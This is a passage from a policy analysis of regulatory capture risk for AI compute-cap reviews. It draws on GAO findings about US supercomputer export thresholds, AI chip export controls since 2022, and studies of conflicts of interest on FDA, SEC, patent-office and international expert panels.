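The 1996 revision came before these conditions existed. The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned a study from Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford University. They concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997. Officials used these findings to set the thresholds.

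GAO found no data to support them. Goodman and his co-authors had named six factors that make a computer hard to control, including its size, its power and the number sold, but their cut-offs were vague. They said, for example, that tracking might become difficult at 200 units or at several thousand. They judged the cost of preventing leakage to be intolerable without estimating it. The departments had also asked what countries of concern could do with such machines. Goodman and his co-authors did not answer because the government had never systematically collected the information, and they recommended that it start collecting it.

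The Defense Department did not do its own threat assessment because, according to a former official, nobody had asked for one. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories already knew a good deal about how foreign weapons designers could use fast computers, but policymakers did not use that knowledge. The Energy Department completed a study in June 1998, two and a half years after the revision, and concluded that China's nuclear programme had the most to gain.

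Among foreign suppliers, GAO found three Japanese companies that competed worldwide. Two of them reported no sales to tier 3 countries, while a German company had made several. Japan and Germany both had export controls similar to the American ones. In a companion report, also titled *Export Controls*, GAO noted that U.S. manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries.

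Commerce replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept and that worldwide availability mattered instead. This argument has some merit, since a weapons designer can use an American computer resold through a third country just as well as a Japanese one. But in its annual report that March, Commerce had described setting controls above foreign availability as the key to making them effective, and it produced no research when GAO asked for some. The Defense Department objected that the Stanford study was only one of many sources. GAO reviewed all four sources that officials named and found that the two conclusions the executive branch had stressed when it announced the change relied on information from the Stanford study alone.

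One decision suggests that officials did not give industry everything it wanted. They set the threshold for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level that the study considered uncontrollable, and could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at it. The analysis was poor, but if the threshold was wrong, the error disadvantaged exporters.

### How industry forecasts became thresholds

In March 1999, senior executives of eleven computer companies joined four trade associations in a public letter urging the president to raise the thresholds. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports (CCRE), which represented companies such as Apple, Dell, IBM, Intel and Unisys, announced the letter in *U.S. Computer Coalition Urges President to Update Computer Export Controls* (1999). President Clinton raised the thresholds four months later.

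The new levels closely followed Intel's product plans. Intel expected computers with four of its next Pentium chips to reach 6,250 MTOPS and computers with eight to reach 12,251, both by July 2000. Clinton set the thresholds at 6,500 and 12,300. In his report to Congress, he justified them by saying that such machines were, or soon would be, too widely available to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) notes that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Without definitions, no sales figure could have counted against the claim. The Defense Department told GAO that manufacturers would produce these systems in the millions, but the department had itself used an industry study that forecast fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines for 2000.

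The president's report addressed national security by discussing the importance of a strong American computer industry. Commerce and Defense defended this approach, saying that the armed forces depended on the industry's technical lead. GAO agreed that economic strength matters to security but noted that Congress had asked about foreign military uses. It recommended that Commerce define its terms. Commerce answered that the terms required judgment and that it would explore defining them.

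By May 2000, the threshold had risen again, and the coalition wanted it higher still. Its co-chair, Dan Hoydysh, who was director of trade, public policy and government affairs at Unisys, asked a Senate committee for a further increase that year and a shorter waiting period (Hoydysh, 2000, *Prepared Testimony of Dan Hoydysh*). He said the leading mass-market chip for multiprocessor computers had performed at 1,167 MTOPS in March 1999 and that Intel's forthcoming Itanium would reach 5,622 MTOPS only eighteen months later. He projected just under 24,000 MTOPS for four-Itanium computers and just under 27,000 for computers with eight of another new Intel chip.

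In August, Clinton set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS. His justification cited two expected computers, a four-processor one of about 24,000 MTOPS and an eight-processor one of 26,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) traces these expectations to information from industry. Intel did not release the Itanium until mid-2001. CCRE welcomed the increase as "a much needed step" and predicted that advances in technology would soon make the new threshold obsolete.

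The companies had a real grievance, and a rule that restricted desktop computers on security grounds needed updating regardless of who asked for the change. Apple had been unable to sell its new G4 personal computer in more than 50 countries for months, because the levels announced in July 1999 did not fully take effect until January 2000. Hoydysh reported that the House of Representatives voted 415 to 8 to cut the waiting period from 180 days to 60.

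GAO's more basic objection was that the controls no longer worked. Buyers could link many cheap, uncontrolled computers into a cluster, and a government laboratory had confirmed that clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS. MTOPS had also become a poor guide to performance. Specialists at a 1997 meeting had found that delivered systems varied by a factor of two from their ratings.

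The August report to Congress covered 22 of the 172 military applications known to run on computers up to the new threshold. The officials responsible had copied from a 1998 study because they lacked the resources to do their own. GAO recommended that the government convene a panel of experts. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already studying the matter, and when GAO asked for documentation, they provided none.

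### The increase to 85,000 MTOPS

On 10 January 2001, ten days before he left office, Clinton raised the threshold from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS. This time his administration took clusters into account, choosing a level that Defense expected other countries to reach by clustering before the end of the year. In the testimony *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, GAO managing director Westin (2001) accepts that this addressed the question of foreign supply. But the new threshold allowed American companies to sell such machines freely to tier 3 countries nearly a year before those countries could build equivalents.

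The report to Congress again did not adequately address military uses and national security. It relied largely on studies from 1995 and 1998, but omitted the 1998 study's finding that computers rated up to 85,000 MTOPS could run all but four of the 194 militarily significant applications it listed. The report also did not discuss what Russia or China might do with the machines.

Clinton also raised the notification level to 85,000, which ended routine checks on sales below the licence threshold. Westin reports the results of those checks from February 1998 to September 2000. Exporters submitted 3,764 completed notifications, and Commerce asked for a full licence application in 204 cases. It denied 12 of those applications and returned 153 without granting a licence, some because it was worried about the buyer and others because information was missing. The checks therefore stopped at most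 165 dangerous sales.

Clinton proposed going further and abolishing almost all controls on computer hardware in favour of stronger controls on sensitive software, although nobody had yet developed those controls. The analysis behind the proposal relied on a Defense Department paper's claim that tier 3 countries had the expertise to build clusters of any performance. Defense officials could not show GAO any evidence for this claim.

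### Ten named suppliers, one actual machine

In August 2001, CCRE wrote to the Commerce Department to request another increase. Industry representatives told Defense officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, that China was the important long-term market, and that foreign competitors would capture it unless the threshold rose. These servers performed at close to 190,000 MTOPS. On 28 December, President Bush notified Congress of a new threshold of 190,000 MTOPS, which the State, Defense, Commerce and Energy Departments had recommended (Bush, 2001, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on Digital Computer Exports*).

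The accompanying report named ten companies, five of them American, as producers of the 32-processor server. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one in May 2002. The others either planned to start in 2003 or later or had no plans to start, because the software and customers were lacking. According to a market research firm, no manufacturer had shipped such a server in the first quarter of that year. Unisys's director of government affairs still co-chaired the coalition that had asked for the change.

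Commerce had a formal procedure for checking such claims, the foreign availability assessment. Officials told GAO they had not used it because industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also said the department lacked the resources. Staff had instead held meetings and read the manufacturers' websites, and GAO found little in their files beyond what was in the coalition's letter. Commerce later said it had completed a market analysis but did not supply it.

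The department's own records suggested that demand was low. In 2001 it received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold none to China, Russia or India that year. These figures weaken the case for urgency, but they also suggest that the licence requirement blocked very few exports.

Computers up to the new threshold could meet 98% of the U.S. military's computing needs. The Defense officials who prepared the report said the level was based on the market and on their view of what the government could still control, not on military uses.

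Commerce had rejected a similar argument from makers of semiconductor equipment, who offered proof that foreign rivals were selling to restricted destinations. Its acceptance of the computer makers' argument therefore did not reflect a general policy of deferring to industry. By GAO's account, though, the computer makers had the weaker evidence.

### The departments' replies

Commerce Secretary Donald Evans maintained the administration had conducted a thorough review. His department conceded the market might not have developed as quickly as expected. It denied that the coalition's letter was the only prompt, saying that most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that agrees on export controls by consensus, wanted to drop controls on computers altogether. GAO answered that the Commerce and Defense officials who had written the report confirmed that the letter had set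 off the formal effort. The Defense Department said it was reviewing computer controls but did not respond to the findings.

The State Department's reply was more substantial. It accepted that the analysis had gaps but denied that they mattered, because nobody could control high-performance computing any longer. It said that clusters could do almost everything a restricted machine could, and that weapons designers did not need results in real time and could run their calculations somewhat more slowly on uncontrolled computers. America's own nuclear laboratories were moving to clusters, it added, and some restricted countries might be among the best at writing software for them. If this was right, no threshold would stop a determined buyer, and the choice between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS affected only American sales.

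GAO had called the controls ineffective for this reason in December 2000, and Commerce quoted the passage back to it. GAO replied that clusters were slower and harder to operate, so a buyer who could order a finished machine would still be better off. A Defense Department analysis completed in October 2001 reached a similar conclusion and warned against using clusters as a reason to remove controls on all classes of computer. Defense officials disagreed about what foreign buyers could build: two of the department's technology offices thought they could already build clusters of more than 190,000 MTOPS, while the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they still faced serious obstacles.

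The State Department was probably right that the thresholds had to rise and that they would soon be pointless. Its argument gives less support for setting the new threshold at 190,000 or for applying it in January 2002. The president's report had based that level on the 32-processor server and left the effect of clustering for a later study.

The State Department also opposed replacing MTOPS with the leading alternative, adjusted gigaflops, partly because industry experts said it would favour some vendors' designs over others. A compute-cap review would face the same difficulty whenever it revised how it counted FLOP.

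### Capture, weak analysis or a sound decision

Capture requires that the regulated party did something that probably changed the outcome (see section 1). The computer industry's coalition wrote letters, testified and supplied forecasts, all of which are easy to document. The coalition's effect on the outcome varied from one revision to the next.

Thresholds would have risen even without industry lobbying. Chips on general sale became several times faster within a few years, and an ordinary personal computer crossed the limit in 1999. Most Wassenaar members wanted to end the controls, and administrations of both parties raised the level. The 1996 revision looks like the result of weak analysis rather than capture, because officials set part of it more strictly than their own study suggested. In 2001 the Clinton administration at least based its number on a projection of what other countries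 could build.

The 2002 increase is different because industry supplied the evidence for both the level and the date, Commerce did not use its own means of checking that evidence, and the claim was wrong for nine of the ten companies. Without the coalition's letter, officials would probably have waited until more manufacturers had such a server, which meant 2003 at the earliest. This is a reasonable but mild case of information capture. Nobody has shown that the companies lied rather than believed an optimistic product schedule, or that any official received a favour. It is also unknown whether the early increase harmed the public interest, because the government never made the security assessment that could have settled the question.

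GAO's evidence has limits. GAO judged whether presidents had met the requirements of the law, not where the threshold should have been. Members of Congress who were worried about exports had requested several of its reviews. The National Security Council, which coordinated the decisions, refused GAO access to its analyses of the 1996 revision and declined to discuss the 2002 one, so the final deliberations remain unknown. The officials involved also wanted to promote exports, as official policy directed, so they already shared the industry's aim and did not need to be captured.

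The 1998 Act did little to improve the decisions. Presidents sent Congress five reports under it between July 1999 and December 2001, and GAO found that every one lacked a proper assessment of the effect on national security. All five threshold increases went ahead. Congress could have given officials a reason to do the required analysis by blocking any threshold change that lacked it. The same rule would backfire in a compute-cap review, because anyone who wanted the cap to stay high could delay a cut by challenging the analysis.

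### AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100, made by Nvidia, the leading supplier of chips for training AI models, met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a data link of only 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified its faster H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

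Commerce closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the condition on data links, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also began to count processing power per unit of chip area and added a lower band of restrictions, which started at a score of 2,400 for large chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It was weak for training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps when a company runs a finished model, and the thresholds did not count memory speed. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit, she would restrict it "the very next day". The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

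Designing a product to fit under a limit is lawful, and it is not capture, because the company takes the rule as given. Nvidia said publicly that the A800 met the government's test. But the episode shows how quickly a regulated company can respond to a tighter threshold. Nvidia offered a compliant chip within weeks in 2022, while the government took about a year to respond to the A800 and about seventeen months to respond to the H20. Under a compute cap, developers could similarly move computation from training to any stage of development that the rule did not count.

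The next decisions loosened the controls. In July 2025 the Trump administration said that it would grant licences for the H20, and in August the president confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China in return for 25%. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20. Under a January 2026 rule, Commerce would review such sales case by case, rather than presume refusal, for chips that scored below 21,000 and stayed within a limit on memory speed. Exporters also had to meet conditions on independent testing and volume. The threshold stayed at 4,800 throughout, but officials changed how they treated applications for chips above it, which can loosen a control more than most revisions of the threshold would.

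Nvidia's lobbying is well documented. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly argued that the controls had failed and were helping Chinese competitors, and he met Trump shortly before the H20 decision. Trump told reporters he had first asked for 20% of the revenue and Huang had negotiated him down to 15%.

The claim that Huang's lobbying caused the reversal is an inference. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the H20 decision to trade talks with China over rare-earth minerals, and officials also argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. Any of these reasons might have been enough. Access to a president also does not reliably predict his decisions. In April 2025, NPR reported that the White House had shelved restrictions on the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. Within a week, Nvidia disclosed that the government had just imposed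 the restrictions.

The revenue shares add a conflict of interest that the computer makers' case did not have. A government that takes 15% or 25% of each sale gains directly from loosening the control it decides on.

### Lobbying for a threshold to rise and for a cap to stay

Apart from the tightening of 2023 and the H20 licence requirement of 2025, these decisions loosened export controls, whereas a compute-cap review would have to tighten a limit on training. When the government left an export threshold unchanged, ordinary computers became powerful enough to exceed it and more sales needed a licence, so manufacturers had to ask for a change. GAO traced this lobbying through their letters, testimony and forecasts. An unchanged compute cap loosens by itself, so a developer that wants a looser cap can say nothing, and this capture by delay would leave much less evidence for an auditor to find.

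Industry forecasts would also tend to understate progress instead of overstating it. A review panel could compare what developers tell it with what they tell investors, or with what they tell export officials when they want a threshold raised.

A review of compute thresholds would also need someone to argue against loosening them. In 2003 Commerce invited comments on relaxing its rules for computer technology and software, and the first seven listed in the *Record of Comments* (2003) came from CCRE, two other trade associations, IBM, Intel, Motorola and a small software company. These businesses had a fairly modest stake in the thresholds, since only about 6% of American high-performance computer exports went to tier 3 countries between January 1996 and September 1997, according to GAO. An AI developer would have a larger stake in a compute cap, because it would restrict the developer's most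 important product in every market at once.

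## What studies measure about experts with industry ties and conflict-of-interest rules

The Commerce Department relied on the computer makers' forecasts partly because it had done little analysis of its own. A threshold review would have a panel of experts to do that analysis, but many of the best-informed candidates would be people who have worked for AI developers, own shares in them or hope to be hired by them. Nobody has measured how such ties affect estimates of algorithmic efficiency. The best evidence on the effect of such ties comes from medicine and finance, where researchers can match thousands of recorded decisions to the interests of the people who made them.

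### Votes on drug panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve a new drug or withdraw an old one. The members declare any financial ties to the drug's maker or its competitors. Their votes do not bind the FDA, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency followed them in most cases between 2010 and 2021. When the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was usually more willing to approve.

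In 2005, a committee reviewed the risks of three painkillers. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without such ties. Without the votes of members with ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) describes this case, but its own data, from 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004, show a much weaker link between industry ties and votes.

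Only 76 of those meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a specific drug, and in most of them the vote was unanimous or no member had declared a conflict. In the remaining 23, members with any declared tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug, with a confidence interval of 3% to 17%. The result for ties to the sponsor alone came from 11 meetings and was too imprecise to show a bias in either direction. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, although a competitor would usually prefer a rejection. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may indicate general sympathy with the industry.

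They also recounted the votes without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but no outcome changed. The result is notable because the researchers worked at Public Citizen, a campaign group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote in two groups. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The last column of the table converts her results into percentages, assuming that members without ties vote for the sponsor 60% of the time.

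| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Illustrative share of votes for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sponsor's advisory board only | 4.97 | 88% |

The type of tie matters. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2014) found that committee members who owned shares only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who took speaking fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties. A rule that treats all industry payments alike would therefore exclude some experts who show no detectable bias.

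A difference of nine percentage points rarely decides a vote. The typical meeting in the Lurie study had nine committee members and four voting consultants. If two of these 13 people had ties only to the sponsor, the expected number of favourable votes would rise by about 0.2. This may be why a later paper, reported by Gaffney (2015) in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, concluded that conflicts had little practical effect on outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

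None of these studies can show that the money caused the votes. Companies choose advisory board members who already think well of their products, so an odds ratio of 4.97 may partly reflect that choice. The right rule depends on the cause of the bias. If owning shares changes an expert's judgement, selling them should remove the bias. If he already favoured the company before he owned them, he will still favour it after the sale, and the remedy is to exclude him or to appoint someone who disagrees.

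### Research that companies pay for

Industry can also influence a panel through the studies the panel reads. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials covered by those papers at more than 8,000. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked, so if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

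The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane infers a bias that the standard checks do not detect. Companies can, for example, compare a new drug with a weak rival. They may also pay mainly for trials that they already expect to succeed, which would produce favourable results without any distortion.

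Newer data on prominent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials with mixed funding. The favourable share was only about 15% higher in relative terms, although the odds ratio was 2.9. Publishing the full study plan made no clear difference, with 90% of trials that did so favouring the sponsor, compared with 84% of those that did not. Only five of the 409 trials shared their data.

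The equivalent in a threshold review would be an efficiency study that a developer had paid for. Even with sound statistics and fully described methods, the study could give a low figure because of the benchmark or capability level the developer chose (see section 1). A panel that checked only for errors would miss this. The panel would also have to ask what the figure would have been under other reasonable choices.

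### Favours for a future employer, or a display of skill

Economists disagree about how the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and regulated firms, affects officials' work. Their predictions depend on what firms look for when they hire officials. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, officials go easy on firms that might hire them. Under the human-capital hypothesis, firms hire officials for their knowledge and ability, so an ambitious official has reason to work harder and enforce the rules more strictly.

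deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested the two hypotheses on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms. For each case, deHaan and colleagues recorded the damages, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

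SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won higher damages, in cases that involved damages, but did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures. The difference was clearer for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Compared with joining a middling firm, joining one at the 75th percentile for such work was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. This supports the human-capital hypothesis, because such firms would value a lawyer who had been a tough opponent. But some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff, two settings where connections might be worth more than skill.

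Able lawyers may both win more and get better job offers, so deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving, and the result held. A more serious gap is that the study covers cases only after the SEC has filed charges. The most valuable favour a lawyer could do for a future employer would be to drop an investigation quietly, which would not appear in the data. The study also excludes rule-making, which is what a threshold review would do.

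*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office were 8.5 percentage points more likely to grant an application filed by a law firm that later hired them. The study covered about a million decisions by examiners, many of whom leave for law firms that file patent applications for inventors. It compared how the same examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm, so a generally lenient examiner or a generally excellent firm would not distort the result.

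An examiner might, however, simply like a firm whose applications are good, and then take a job there. Several further tests make this explanation less likely:

- Examiners were also more lenient, by about 5 percentage points, towards other firms in the same postal district as the one that hired them. These firms were possible employers, too.
- The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
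- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old university, a place they had chosen before they decided any application. Examiners who stayed at the office did not.
- Other patents cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker inventions through.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that this does not require a deal. An examiner who merely avoids annoying possible employers would produce the same figures.

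The two studies are compatible. The revolving door seems to make officials lenient when the future employer gains from leniency itself, and strict when the employer gains mainly from the official's skill. A law firm that files patents benefits directly when an examiner grants one. A law firm that defends executives loses nothing when the SEC is strict with another firm's client, and strict enforcement may even bring it business. Working conditions also matter. A junior patent examiner decides largely alone, with a supervisor who rarely objects, and the examiner's name is on every letter to the firm.

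An analyst in a threshold review would have conflicting incentives. AI developers want to hire people who can measure efficiency well, which rewards careful work, but they also gain from a low estimate. If the panel publishes a joint estimate without saying who argued for what, a developer will find it harder to reward members who argued for a low figure. However, the public also can't see whether a member who later joins a developer had consistently argued for low figures.

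Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, considered the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive and turned to a different risk, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarises as cultural bias among the heads of SEC divisions. A division head who has spent a career among financial firms may share their assumptions without wanting anything from them. The post adds that the verdict on the revolving door can vary by agency. There is little evidence on people who arrive from industry. In a sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and the other lawyers.

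### What the rules require

Organisations manage experts' ties to industry with five main tools. Disclosure rules require experts to declare their interests. Recusal keeps a conflicted expert out of a particular decision. A ban on current holdings or jobs keeps experts off the panel unless they give them up. A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between the regulator and a regulated firm. A waiver lets a conflicted expert take part anyway.

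Before each FDA advisory committee meeting, members report their investments, jobs, grants and consulting work on a confidential form, along with the investments of a spouse or dependent child. The FDA can then exclude a member or grant a waiver, either because the interest is too small to affect the member's judgement or because it needs the member's expertise. At the time of the Lurie study, it automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. The FDA must publish the details of each waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

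GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examines how the FDA handled conflicts of interest at 17 meetings on opioid painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025. Of 496 invitations, 15 ended in recusal and one member received a waiver, for shares worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing firms. In seven other cases, the FDA let members take part even though their impartiality might be questioned, and it does not publish those decisions. It relies on what members declare because officials consider other sources unreliable or irrelevant. A 2012 law required the FDA to issue guidance on how it determines what counts as a financial conflict, but the agency had not finalised any by March 2026.

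International bodies differ on whether employees of affected companies may serve at all. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors assess climate research for governments, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. It covers current interests that could significantly impair an expert's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. The policy distinguishes these conflicts from strongly held opinions, which the IPCC tries to balance by choosing authors with different views. The disclosure forms are confidential. In exceptional cases, an author with a conflict may stay if their contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage the conflict.

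The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, has a technical panel that tells governments which substitutes are ready for use. Company employees sit on the panel and its committees. Under terms governments adopted in 2012, members declare their interests every year, the treaty's secretariat publishes the declarations, and members with a conflict may have to step aside from particular topics. Including company employees suited the treaty because companies that sold substitutes stood to gain from stricter limits, so some industry experts had reasons to argue for those limits while others had reasons to argue against them.

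The EU's panel of independent experts under the AI Act has the strictest employment rule of the three. Experts may not be employees of an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during their term, according to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). Terms last two years and are renewable, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The AI Act requires the experts' declarations of interests to be public and the Commission's AI Office to manage conflicts actively.

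An earlier draft would have required experts to have no conflict of interest of any kind, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers (LexisNexis, *EU AI Act secondary legislation*, 2025). The ban on employees and contractors does not mention shares. A researcher who left a developer last month and kept shares worth millions would have to declare them if they might compromise his independence, but the ban would not exclude him. It also would not stop a member from taking a job with a developer as soon as his term ends. The drug-panel studies suggest that the gap on shares matters, since ownership was one of the ties associated with favourable votes. The patent study suggests that the gap on later employment matters too.

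### Whether the rules work

Rules can change what people declare without changing who takes part. In January 2002, the FDA began asking for details of each conflict, including its value and whether it involved the sponsor or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance with these requirements soon exceeded 90%, while the rates of recusal and declared conflict hardly changed. The new rules did not require members to name the competitor, and the share of cases in which they did so fell from 54% to 1%.

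Stricter limits had more effect on membership. A 2007 law capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant. GAO cites two studies that found that waivers fell and associated the decrease after late 2008 with the law, and Gentilini and colleagues report that several studies found fewer conflicts among members afterwards. These findings only compare periods before and after the law, so other changes at the FDA may have contributed. They also do not show whether the committees gave better advice. Removing conflicted members will rarely change the outcome of a vote if their votes are rarely decisive.

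Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their interest. Cain and colleagues offer two reasons: the advisers felt that having warned people entitled them to exaggerate, and they expected people to discount their advice.

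The listeners discounted the advice, but not by enough. An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism in the experiment. Suppose an expert believes that the efficiency gain is 10x. Without disclosure, he tells the panel 7x and the panel believes him. With disclosure, he says 4x, and the panel, suspecting bias, raises this by half to 6x, which is further from the truth than the 7x it would have accepted without disclosure. In the formal models of section 2, a panel that knows an adviser's bias corrects for it accurately on average, but the experiment suggests that real people do not.

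*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a later experimental study, points out that these advisers faced no other pressures, so they had almost nothing to lose by being dishonest. A scientist on a public panel, however, has a reputation to protect (see section 2). Public disclosure can also prevent conflicts before anybody gives advice, since an expert who knows that his consulting contract will appear on a website may decline it. But disclosure can make a listener reluctant to disagree, because rejecting advice after a declared conflict can sound like an accusation. A panel should not treat disclosure as a correction for bias, but it needs the information to apply any stricter rule.

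The case for cooling-off periods is weaker than their popularity suggests. Neither deHaan and colleagues nor Tabakovic and Wollmann tested a cooling-off period, and both papers warn that restrictions on later jobs could deter talented people from public service. Such restrictions could also remove the incentive to work hard that the SEC study seems to have found. In the patent study, examiners also favoured firms that never hired them, so a ban on joining only the firms an official has dealt with would leave much of the incentive for favouritism in place.

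The deterrent also depends on the length of the wait. At an interest rate of 10%, a one-year delay makes a job worth 9% less today, which is a small deterrent if the salary is high. In AI, a researcher might lose much more than that by spending a year away from the largest training runs, because methods change quickly. That larger loss would make the rule more effective but recruitment harder.

### The shortage of independent experts

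The usual objection to strict rules is that the people who know most have industry ties. The Searle Civil Justice Institute notes that critics inside and outside the FDA have warned that keeping conflicted members off committees could make the agency's decisions worse. The objection is stronger for AI. Academic doctors can study a new drug in their own patients, but developers' own researchers hold much of the knowledge about the largest training runs (see section 1), and they often receive part of their pay in shares.

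The evidence from medicine is somewhat reassuring. In the Lurie study, at most 20% of participants had conflicts on 7 of 16 FDA committees, though the share was 51% on the anaesthetics committee. Fields differ, and cancer drugs may be the closest parallel to AI. GAO reports that 673 invitations to the cancer-drug committee between June 2018 and September 2024 led to 57 recusals and 24 waivers, so nearly nine in ten led to neither. However, the FDA had already chosen these people for its committee, so the figures are weak evidence of how many good candidates it had passed over.

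The EU has also filled its AI panel under the ban on employees and contractors. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* states that it recruited 60 independent experts. This shows that capable people are available, but they may not know how much compute a developer's unpublished methods save. No appointment rule can supply that knowledge, because the current employees who have it owe their employer secrecy. If a panel admitted them, they would have votes but might not share their data.

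A review body could hear experts with industry ties as witnesses without giving them votes. FDA committees may already include a non-voting industry representative, whom the conflict-of-interest rules do not cover. In April 2025, the FDA's commissioner announced that he would remove these representatives wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust. Removing a member who cannot vote does little to protect the vote count, and the committee loses someone it can question openly as a representative of industry.

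But witnesses can be biased. Gentilini and colleagues found that speakers with financial ties in the public sessions of FDA meetings consistently had higher odds of favouring the drug, by a factor of 3.0 to 6.1. People who benefit from a product or a payment are also more likely to attend. According to HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval*, 82% of speakers supported approval and 11% opposed it. In an analysis described by PharmaVoice, speakers disclosed a conflict in 43% of 1,481 testimonies, and disclosure was voluntary. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which sponsors had flown a speaker to the meeting.

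At least 32 of the testimonies in the Lurie study came from patient groups that received funding from a company the meeting could affect. Kanter and Mankowitz note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026) that the FDA has paid less attention to such indirect ties than to those of its scientists. A threshold review could have the same problem with a university laboratory or non-profit that depends on a developer for money or free computing time. Witnesses should therefore face the same disclosure duties as panel members, and the panel should choose some witnesses itself instead of hearing only those who ask to speak.

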